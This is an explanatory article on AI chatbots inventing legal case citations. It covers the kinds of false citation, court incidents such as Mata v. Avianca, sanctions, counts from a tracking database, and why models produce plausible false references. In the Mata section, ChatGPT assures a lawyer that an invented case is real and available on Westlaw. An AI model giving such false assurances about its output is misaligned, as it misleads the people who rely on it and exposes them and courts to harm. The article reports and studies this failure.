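# Fabricated Case Citations from AI Chatbots, and Retrieval from Legal Databases as a Remedy

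## What a case citation does, and the ways it can be false

Since 2023, courts in the United States and elsewhere have received documents that rely on nonexistent judicial decisions. Usually, a lawyer or a person representing themselves has asked a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for supporting cases, and it has supplied plausible but false names, dates and reference numbers. Some judges have relied on invented cases too. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The most commonly proposed remedy is retrieval, in which the system first fetches real legal texts, then writes its answer from them and cites each one. How much this helps depends on how a citation can be wrong, and it can be wrong in many ways even when the case exists.

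In common-law countries, such as the United States and England, legislatures write statutes, but judges settle much of what the law requires by deciding individual disputes. A court often publishes an opinion giving the reasons for its decision. The legal rule on which the decision rests is called the holding. In later disputes, lower courts must follow the holdings of the courts above them (binding authority), while a court in another state may find a holding persuasive but is free to ignore it. The aim is for people in the same position to get the same answer and to be able to find out beforehand what it will be. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of case law to a chain novel, in which each judge adds a chapter to what earlier judges wrote.

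So a lawyer who merely asserts a rule in a brief has shown the judge very little. The citation is the evidence. It lets the judge and the opponent go to the earlier decision and see for themselves, and by including it the lawyer vouches that the decision is there and that it supports the sentence. American lawyers have a professional duty to check this before filing, as Verma (2026) notes in *Is this Citation on Point?*

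### The parts of a citation

Verma takes apart a real citation to a decision from a lawsuit against the bank UBS:

*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003)

| Part | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | Zubulake v. UBS Warburg | The two sides of the lawsuit |
| Volume | 217 | The book within the series |
| Reporter | F.R.D. | The series, *Federal Rules Decisions* |
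| First page | 309 | Where the opinion begins |
| Pincite | 322 | The page offered in support of the statement |
| Court | S.D.N.Y. | The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York |
| Year | 2003 | When the court decided |

A reporter citation consists of the volume, the reporter and the first page of the decision. Almost always, only one decision starts on that page, though two short orders occasionally share one. Many decisions never appear in a printed volume, so commercial publishers assign them their own numbers, such as 2019 WL 1396975, where WL stands for Westlaw. A citation can be checked because its parts overlap, so the names, court and year should all match the decision found at that page or under that number.

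A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. ChatGPT and similar chatbots use such models. When a model writes from its training alone, with no documents to consult, the result is a closed-book answer. In a closed-book answer, the model produces case names and page numbers without access to any court opinion.

A legal database is a searchable collection of court decisions and other legal texts. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two dominant American ones, charge for access. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, is free but has gaps. A citator is a service that records how later decisions have treated a case, so a lawyer can see whether a higher court has reversed it. Westlaw's citator is KeyCite, and LexisNexis's is Shepard's. CourtListener has no information on whether a case is still good law, according to Liu and colleagues.

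### Six kinds of false citation

Liu and colleagues examined filings in which courts or opponents had found bad citations and sorted the errors into five kinds. The simplest is the nonexistent case. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a Nevada lawsuit, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a decision that does not exist. Detecting this kind of error takes a lookup, a search for the case's name and number in a database. An empty result proves that a case doesn't exist only if the database is complete. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them, and could not find 2,854 of them in CourtListener. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which a free database often cannot match to a case.

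A mismatched name and reference is harder to spot because the number belongs to a real decision. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, at 2019 WL 1396975. The decision at that number is *Dolberry v. Jakob*, from a federal court in New York. A lookup catches the error if the checker compares the name that comes back with the name in the brief, but software that tests only whether the number exists will miss it.

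A citation can also name the right case but give the wrong pincite, the page number where the cited material is supposed to appear. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found this error in a brief by a federal prosecutor's office. The brief cited pages 295 and 296 of *Sierra Club v. United States Department of the Interior* for a statement that appears nowhere in the opinion, which ends on page 295. A page number past the end of an opinion is easy to spot, but a checker has to open the page to catch a wrong number within the opinion. Verma illustrates this by altering a real citation to a securities case about a Trump casino, moving the pincite from page 364 to page 371. The sentence in question concerns reading a company's statements in context, while page 371 is about competition among casinos in Atlantic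 City. The checker also needs a copy with the official page numbers, which free versions sometimes lack.

People also make this mistake without AI. The Fifth Circuit's order in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, which sanctions a lawyer for AI-generated citations, cites page 151 of a decision that begins on page 443, presumably a typo for 451.

A citation can identify a real opinion correctly but attribute to it a quotation the court never wrote. The *Zubulake* citation above comes from a real filing and is correct in every part. The filing attached to it a two-sentence quotation about lawyers' duty to monitor compliance, ending "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." Those words are not in the opinion, although Verma notes that the general idea fits other opinions in the same litigation. To catch this, a checker needs to search the opinion's full text for the quoted words, allowing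 for brackets and ellipses. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 suspect quotations from a single reply brief. Fifteen were attributed to published decisions and one to the opponent's own brief.

A citation misrepresents content when the case exists but does not support the statement it is cited for. A lawyer in *Jakes v. Youngblood* told a Pennsylvania court that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires a person suing for defamation to show the precise content and origin of the words. Liu and colleagues report that the *Blackwell* opinion contains nothing on identifying the defamatory words in a complaint. Sometimes a brief states the opposite of what the court decided. The brief in *Fletcher* cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing an award of sanctions that the court in *Lewis* had affirmed.

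There is no quick way to check whether an opinion supports the claim it is cited for, because the checker has to read it. The checker can stop after finding a supporting passage, but has to read to the end to be sure that none exists. The task also takes judgment, since two passages can discuss the same doctrine and support different conclusions.

The taxonomy of Liu and colleagues has only those five categories, but it should also include the real case, accurately described, that is no longer good law because a later decision has overruled, reversed or replaced it. Lawyers were citing such cases long before chatbots existed. In *United States v. Salameh*, in 1993, a federal judge admonished a lawyer for not disclosing that an appeals court had vacated (set aside) the single decision on which the lawyer's argument rested. Judge Castel (2023) mentions this in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, the case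 that made invented citations famous.

An opinion's text stays the same after another court overrules it, so a checker has to look up its later history in a citator. Even that can mislead. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, that applied the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The tool linked instead to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which merely describes the *Casey* test. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and it carried a positive Shepard's symbol. A lawyer who checked its status would have found nothing wrong, even though the test was no longer good law.

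### Existence and support

Nonexistent cases and mismatched names are errors of existence, because there is no case under the cited name at the cited reference. Looking up the citation is enough to detect them. A lookup does not detect wrong pincites, invented quotations, misrepresented content or overruled cases, where the case exists but does not support the statement attached to it. In what follows, a *fabricated citation* is one with an error of existence, and a *misgrounded citation* is one that leads to a real source that does not support the statement.

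When the airline Avianca answered the brief in *Mata*, its lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases and that the few they did find did not stand for what the brief claimed. They put the names of the missing cases in quotation marks so that the judge could tell them from the real ones.

This distinction has become more important. Elrod observed in February 2026 that the problem often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases. A single citation can also contain both kinds of error, such as a mismatched name and an invented quotation.

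Some citations are hard to classify as either fabricated or mistaken. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", but the decision at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Liu and colleagues count the citation as hallucinated, which seems right, because a reader who looks up the number finds a decision the sentence wasn't about. An ordinary typing error can have the same result, though. In one of the pre-chatbot briefs in their collection, the lawyer wrote 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. When the error is a typo, a search by name will usually find the intended decision, so a careful checker searches by name as well as by number before deciding that a case was made up.

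A correct rule attached to the wrong case is a purer test. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that the legal contentions in the *Fivehouse* brief were valid, although its quotations and its accounts of holdings were false. Is that a false citation if the law is as the lawyer said? Yes. The sentence about the law is true and the sentence about the case is not, and the reader was relying on the second to believe the first. The California Court of Appeal, in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), heard a version of the opposite argument from a lawyer who said that his misattributed points found support in cases he had not cited. The judges replied that finding authority for an argument was his job and not theirs. (They also thought his arguments were wrong.)

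A false quotation can look harmless when it accurately paraphrases the original. Liu and colleagues give an example from a brief that predates chatbots, in which the lawyer quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the original has "so abstract and sweeping". The case supports the lawyer's sentence about as well as it would have with the correct quotation.

In *Fivehouse*, the parties disputed whether the plaintiff could add material to the record of an agency's decision. The government's brief quoted the appeals court in *Ohio Valley Environmental Coalition v. Aracoma Coal* as holding that review "is limited" to the record before the agency. The judges had written "typically limited", and explained why courts often look beyond the record in environmental cases. Omitting "typically" removed the room for exceptions, which were what the parties were arguing about. A checker who finds similar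 language in an opinion still has to check whether the quoted words appear there and whether the quotation preserves their meaning.

### What counts as a "hallucination"

The popular word for all of this is *hallucination*, but people who publish figures about it define it differently. To measure how often ChatGPT models go wrong, Liu and colleagues count a citation as hallucinated only if no real case corresponds to it or the name does not match the reference. This checks only whether the cited case exists, and they describe the result as a lower bound. But in the same paper's taxonomy, they apply the word to all five categories.

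Magesh and colleagues use a broader definition. They consider an answer hallucinated if it contains a false statement of fact or law, or if it falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. They classify a correct answer with no citation as incomplete rather than hallucinated. Their definition covers the overruled *Casey* rule, as well as errors unrelated to citations. Elrod quotes another judge's even looser definition, under which a program hallucinates when it generates facts that are untrue "or at least not quite true".

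The companies that sell legal research tools have used the word "hallucination" more narrowly. Magesh and colleagues found one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to reserve it for invented cases, statutes and regulations, and another who defined it as "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was defensible only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that by that standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, would be free of hallucinations.

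The number of hallucinations in the *Fivehouse* brief depends heavily on the definition. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reviewed eight faulty passages in the brief that cited three decisions, all of which exist under the names and numbers given. By the count that Liu and colleagues use for ChatGPT, none of the eight is a hallucination. If false claims about what a source supports also count, all eight are, or perhaps seven if the missing "typically" is excused.

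Error rates are also hard to compare when studies count different units. Liu and colleagues report a share of citations, while Magesh and colleagues report a share of answers. An answer with ten citations, one of them to a case that does not exist, scores 10 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second.

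## Invented cases in court: what happened and how courts responded

### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit and injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, and Mata filed this suit in February 2022. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss it as too late, his lawyers argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, because a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. The judge eventually rejected this argument, holding that nothing pauses the Convention's time limit.

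In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel (2023) reconstructed how the lawyers had researched their argument. Steven Schwartz wrote the brief, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz had always practiced in state courts and could not appear in this federal one. Their firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave only limited access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

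Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" (tolled means paused), rather than asking whether the argument was right. ChatGPT answered in general terms, without citing a case. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, "specific holdings" and "more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

LoDuca read the brief for style and filed it on March 1, 2023, without looking at any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and Schwartz did not withdraw the brief. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He told the court that he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to access and "just never thought it could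 be made up."

In April, Castel, who could not find the cases either, ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time and falsely said he was on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 he filed what he swore were copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written six of these texts.

The invented *Varghese* opinion has a docket number, the names of three real judges and quotations from earlier cases, but its account is inconsistent. It starts as a suit by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a suit by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. His bankruptcy changes from one type to another without explanation, and the text breaks off before any conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.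 The ninth decision, which LoDuca reported that he could not locate, was also invented, and *Varghese* cited it.

Schwartz did not admit using ChatGPT until May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions. He attached screenshots to his affidavit in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and received the reply that it was, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis carried it. In a second affidavit, in June, he swore that he had asked only after the May order, when he already suspected that the case was fake. His first affidavit had suggested that he tried to check the case and got a false assurance, and the exchange, the best-known part of the story, is usually presented that way. Castel treated the change in Schwartz's account as evidence of bad faith.

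Avianca had not asked for sanctions, and a judge in that court who raises them on his own initiative must find "subjective bad faith", meaning that the lawyer knew the truth or deliberately avoided learning it. Careless research is not enough. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing a brief without reading any of the cases it cited, and by lying about the vacation. He found that Schwartz had done so by not disclosing his failed search for *Varghese*, and by claiming that ChatGPT had merely "supplemented" his research when it was the only source of his arguments. Castel wrote that if the two had admitted the truth in March or April, the record "now would look quite different".

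Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. They also had to write to Mata and to each real judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. Castel did not order an apology, "because a compelled apology is not a sincere apology."

### Later incidents

*Mata* was the first famous case of its kind but not the first. *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists a Western Australian appeal from May 2023 in which a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, perhaps with ChatGPT's help.

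Within a year the problem had reached American appeals courts. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer's brief to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, relied on a decision that ChatGPT had invented. The judges referred her to the court's grievance panel for failing to check whether her argument was valid, as Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*.

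In *Fletcher*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit tested a lawyer's excuse. A trial judge had ordered a different lawyer to pay about $33,000 for suing without even a minimal investigation. He appealed, and a colleague at his firm wrote the reply brief that contained the 16 suspect quotations. He won the appeal. The court then asked the colleague how she had verified the brief, and she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", naming several free websites. The judges went through the case summaries on those sites and found none of the false quotations. They concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and fined her $2,500. Elrod added that the colleague would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been forthcoming.

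The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerns an asylum case handled by a California immigration firm. The firm prohibited AI. Unlicensed law graduates wrote its legal arguments, and its licensed lawyers did not normally check the citations. One brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742" and "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962", neither of which exists. The government's lawyers did not point this out, but a lawyer at the firm noticed while preparing for the hearing. His colleague, who had signed the brief, asked the court to correct two "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198, and *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098.

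No slip of the keyboard turns one of those citations into the other, and the judges inferred that the lawyers had looked for the nearest real names in order to hide where the invented ones came from. Nor did the real cases support the brief. It had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can back up an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to say that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence. So the correction replaced a fabricated citation with a misgrounded one. At the hearing, the lawyer who had first noticed the false citations denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court imposed monetary sanctions on both men and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. (Their clients won.)

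A Delaware lawyer made a similar repair in *Leiske v. Kidd*, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). Opponents complained that his brief contained invented quotations and false accounts of real cases. He admitted that he had used AI without checking its citations, and filed a corrected brief the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false accounts unchanged.

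In an adversarial system, the opponent is supposed to catch invented citations, as Avianca's lawyers did. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a contract dispute between a lawyer and a small Mississippi city, neither side did. FindLaw reports that two filings by the city and one by its opponent contained invented citations, and that all four lawyers in the case had signed. Judge Sharion Aycock found the problem when she could not locate the authorities, and in June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case. The law firm Steptoe quotes her as writing that a "practice of blindly relying on technology" had produced the citations.

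Judges also miss invented cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia trial judge's order that an appeals court vacated in mid-2025. The order appears to be the first known ruling in which a judge sided with someone who relied on cases an AI had seemingly invented. Other judges have had to withdraw their own opinions. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew one in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. He later told a Senate committee chairman that an intern had used ChatGPT. An invented case does more harm in a ruling than in a brief, because later readers have good reason to trust a court's citations. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

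The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, from June 2025, in which the High Court considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that such conduct could amount to contempt of court. Fabricated citations continued to appear after the ruling. In November 2026, two High Court judges called a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the citation apparently came from an AI answer generated during an ordinary internet search, which suggests that the problem is not confined to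 people who choose to open a chatbot.

### How many cases

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether invented citations were a problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found 116 cases from 12 countries in it that May. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 in late November 2026.

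| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 |
| End of 2025 | about 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

A running total like this almost always goes up, so it doesn't show whether the problem is growing. The quarterly figures that Robert reports fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and there were 117 in the fourth by November 23.

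The drop in the last of those numbers is smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. On May 17 the database held 1,455 cases. The November figures imply that courts had decided roughly 1,630 by that date, so about 175, more than a month's worth, were still missing. This estimate assumes that the quarterly figures go by date of decision and that decisions were spread evenly over the spring. A similar delay now could account for the entire apparent drop in the fourth quarter. The fall from the first quarter to the third, a little under a fifth, is more likely to be real. But a decision comes weeks or months after the filing it concerns, so even that fall partly reflects what people were filing in late 2025 and early 2026.

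People without lawyers account for most of the cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, counts over 2,000 cases, of which more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Of the 50 entries that Charlotin dates from January 13 to January 26, 2026, 30 concern self-represented litigants, 18 concern lawyers, one concerns a prosecutor in California, and one concerns a judge in India. Forty-three of the 50 are American. That share reflects access to court records as much as where people misuse AI, since Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court information is easiest to get.

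National counts fill some of the gap. In Canada, one count found 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October 2026, up from the two or three British cases Lee knew of in February 2025. Lee attributes 64 percent of the entries to people representing themselves and 18 percent to lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Almost half come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, which hears matters such as tax appeals.

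Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The count was not limited to invented citations. One case involved a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking statement on behalf of a victim's family.

Most of the American law firms involved in these cases are small. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 cases from Charlotin's database up to October 2025 and found that 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Most American lawyers work in small practices, so this doesn't show how much more likely they are to file an invented case than lawyers at large firms. It does fit *Mata*, in which a small firm lacked the expensive databases. Only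 34 of the 114 decisions identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, and research products from Westlaw and LexisNexis in a few.

Usually, nobody has established which program was at fault, or even that one was used. In 42 of the 50 January entries, the "AI tool" column reads "Implied". The judge or Charlotin saw a case that did not exist and inferred that AI had invented it. That inference is reasonable, since people rarely invent a whole case with a plausible reporter number by accident. It is weaker for misquotations, which lawyers also made before 2022. Lee warns that an entry in his own collection does not establish that anyone used AI.

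The counts also have ordinary flaws. One Maryland case appears twice among the 50, under two spellings of the defendant's name. Charlotin included a Kansas case after his own citation-checking software found invented material in the brief, though the court had not determined whether it contained any.

A larger limitation is that the database records only decisions in which a court discussed the problem. It omits false citations that both the other side and the judge missed, those in cases that settled before the court addressed them, and those the judge ignored while ruling on other grounds. Of the 50 January entries, 47 include at least one fabricated case, and only three consist entirely of false quotations or other errors about real ones. Chatbots probably don't err in that proportion, and courts catch more of the fabricated cases because a quick lookup exposes them. The total of 2,334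 is therefore a lower bound on fabricated citations that reached a court, and a very poor measure of misgrounded ones.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and says that he was wrong. They are partly answering different questions, since two thousand is small compared with the number of documents courts receive, but it is still a lot of people basing claims on law that does not exist, most of them without a lawyer to warn them.

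### The duty to check

Courts could already punish all of this under existing law. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. As Castel put it, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The rule also covers people without lawyers. The certification applies again whenever the signer later relies on the filing, which is why the *Mata* lawyers could not safely stay silent after Avianca's reply.

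Rule 11 is more lenient when the opponent complains, because the lawyer then has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The court considers whether the filing was unreasonable only after that period, and it does not have to find bad faith. A lawyer who responds promptly to a letter from the other side can therefore often avoid any penalty.

Appeals courts have separate rules, and the Ninth Circuit explained at length in *LNU* what they require. A lawyer violates them by signing and filing a brief with false citations. The judges said they were not punishing the use of AI, since "the rules are not violated at the point of research and drafting". It makes no difference whether a false citation came from a program or a tired graduate, or whether another case would have supported the point. One quotation in the brief did appear in a different opinion, but the judges held that this only proved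 a correct citation had been available.

The duty the judges described covers both invented and misdescribed cases. The lawyer who signs a brief has to read each case it cites, not just check that the case exists and is roughly on topic. The judges thought that misdescribed cases "may prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run" than invented ones, because they are harder to notice. They also said that a lawyer who discovers an invented case in a brief already filed must immediately tell the court and the other side, say what kind of error it is, and explain how it happened.

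The American Bar Association, the main national lawyers' organization, took the same position in July 2024. Its Formal Opinion 512, which is only advisory, applies existing professional duties to the use of generative AI, including competence, honesty toward the court and supervision of other people's work.

There is more disagreement about whether courts should add rules specifically about AI. The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that would have required every lawyer and self-represented litigant to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. The proposal drew 13 public comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped it. Elrod describes that decision without regret in *Fletcher*.

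The objection is legally sound, but a certificate could still be a useful reminder, particularly to people who have never heard of Rule 11. Florida has now adopted such a requirement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a change to the state's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A filer can confirm that an authority exists by looking it up, but "accurately cited" is less clear, since a citation can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence it follows.

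Some judges have devised more practical checks for past offenders. Among the January entries in Charlotin's database, a federal judge in Georgia required a lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every future filing that he had personally checked each citation and quotation. A Montana court told a self-represented litigant to file hard copies of every authority he cited. That order is clever because an invented case has no real opinion to copy, although the lawyers in *Mata* did file fake opinions that ChatGPT had written.

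### Sanctions, and whether they deter

Most people whom courts catch citing invented cases pay nothing. In the 50 January entries, courts gave a warning in 18 and ordered someone to pay in only four. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes one of the mildest responses to a lawyer, in which an appeals court only reminded a creditor's attorney to "exercise care and diligence". One judge dissented and wanted sanctions like those in other recent cases. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

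Fines are usually a few thousand dollars. Mealey's *Attorney Hit With $1,001 Sanction, CLE For Fake Citations* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California fined an attorney $1,001, ordered training and circulation of the ruling within the firm, and held that even a single instance of fake citation warrants sanctions. In January 2026, a Florida court issued a $7,000 costs order and required the lawyer to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

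Losing the right to practice is a far harsher penalty for a lawyer than any of these fines. In *Withers* the fines totaled $8,000, but Aycock also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years, according to Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026).

People who represent themselves have no law license to lose, and judges often let them off with a warning, but not always. In August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a married couple representing themselves to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal, as California Courts' *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports. Such fees can easily exceed what a lawyer pays in fines.

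The severity of a penalty depends heavily on what the lawyer does after getting caught. Castel, Elrod and the Ninth Circuit all wrote that they would or might have been more lenient with lawyers who had admitted what they had done. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases with sanctions and found that judges in many of them said admitting AI use was the simplest way to get a lighter penalty. This gives lawyers a good reason to confess but much less reason to check a brief before filing it, because a lawyer who cites an invented case and apologizes promptly may lose very little.

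Penalties have not strongly deterred lawyers from citing invented cases. Willison guessed in 2023 that the *Mata* story would spread so widely that it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. The story did spread, but two years later he was counting 20 new cases in a single month. Elrod wrote in February 2026 that the problem was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin's database then held 239 cases involving American lawyers, about twice as many as Pfefferkorn had found four months earlier. But far more people were using AI by then, so the penalties may still have had some deterrent effect.

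Individual histories are more telling, because the warning reached the lawyer concerned. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case each in her sample, one of whom had four in 30 days. A federal judge in Texas had formally rebuked the lawyer in *Fletcher* eight months earlier for reckless conduct of a case, and she had sworn that her firm was taking measures. In *LNU*, after the Ninth Circuit had ordered the lawyer to explain himself, he replaced the same nonexistent "Eduardo v. Garland" in another client's brief and again called it merely an error. These histories cover only the failures, because a lawyer who was frightened into checking every citation does not appear in any database.

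Policies and training also have a mixed record. The immigration firm in *LNU* had banned AI altogether. Brinsa notes that the lawyer in *Leiske* chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court spared the firm and made him pay $2,500 himself. Pfefferkorn points out that professional training won't reach people who represent themselves. Most of them also won't have read about earlier fines.

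The decline during 2026 is the best evidence that something is working. It came while AI use was still rising, at least among law students working at firms as summer associates. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of them said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Stiffer sanctions such as the suspensions in June came too late to explain a fall that had begun by the spring. Charlotin gives most of the credit to better models and tools. If he is right, software companies have done more than judges to keep invented cases out of court. The decline may also overstate the improvement, if newer models instead make errors about real cases that courts are slower to catch.

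## Why a model without sources invents cases

The *Mata* lawyer thought ChatGPT was a search engine. A search engine retrieves existing documents, though they may be irrelevant or outdated. A chatbot giving a closed-book answer retrieves nothing and produces a case name the same way it produces every other word, by continuing the text.

### How a model writes a citation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a vast collection of documents, which includes American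 court opinions.

In legal writing, a citation usually follows a statement of law. When a user asks for supporting cases, a citation is therefore the likely continuation, and the model writes one without checking whether the case exists.

One false citation mentioned earlier, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993), shows which parts a model can get right this way. Many disputes over subpoenas carry that name. The volume number, reporter and page number follow in the standard order. "F.2d" is the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes federal appeals court decisions, and the Second Circuit is one of those courts. The series ended in 1993 with volume 999, so volume 995 fits the year. The pincite is a few pages after the first page, as expected. These patterns hold across hundreds of thousands of citations, and a model can learn them without remembering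 any particular case.

No regularity connects the name to the numbers 995 and 348. They depend on when the publisher received the opinion and how much space the earlier opinions in the volume took up. A model that has learned ten thousand other citations is no better placed to work out this one. If the pairing appeared often in the training text, the right digits will have a high probability. Otherwise the probability is spread over many plausible digits, and the software picks some anyway. Here, everything that follows a rule came out right, and the pairing came out wrong: the decision on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

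Once a model starts to cite a case, it is also unlikely to break off and write that there isn't one, because lawyers don't publish briefs that do this. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, note that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is improbable for this reason.

Writing one token at a time can commit a model to a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala think this matters less than it seems, because any way of assigning probabilities to whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token. They point to the older trigram models, which predicted each word from the two before it and mostly produced gibberish. Invented facts were not a major problem with those models, since a model has to get the form of a citation right before anyone will believe the content.

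### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala also proved a lower limit on how often a model must state falsehoods, under idealized conditions. They consider arbitrary facts, whose truth no rule can settle. Their main example is who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The training documents contain no errors, state at most one such fact each, and are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
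- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- The training documents give no clue about which of the statements missing from them are true.
- The model writes without a prompt.

The bound also depends on how well calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she predicts a 30 percent chance. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text.

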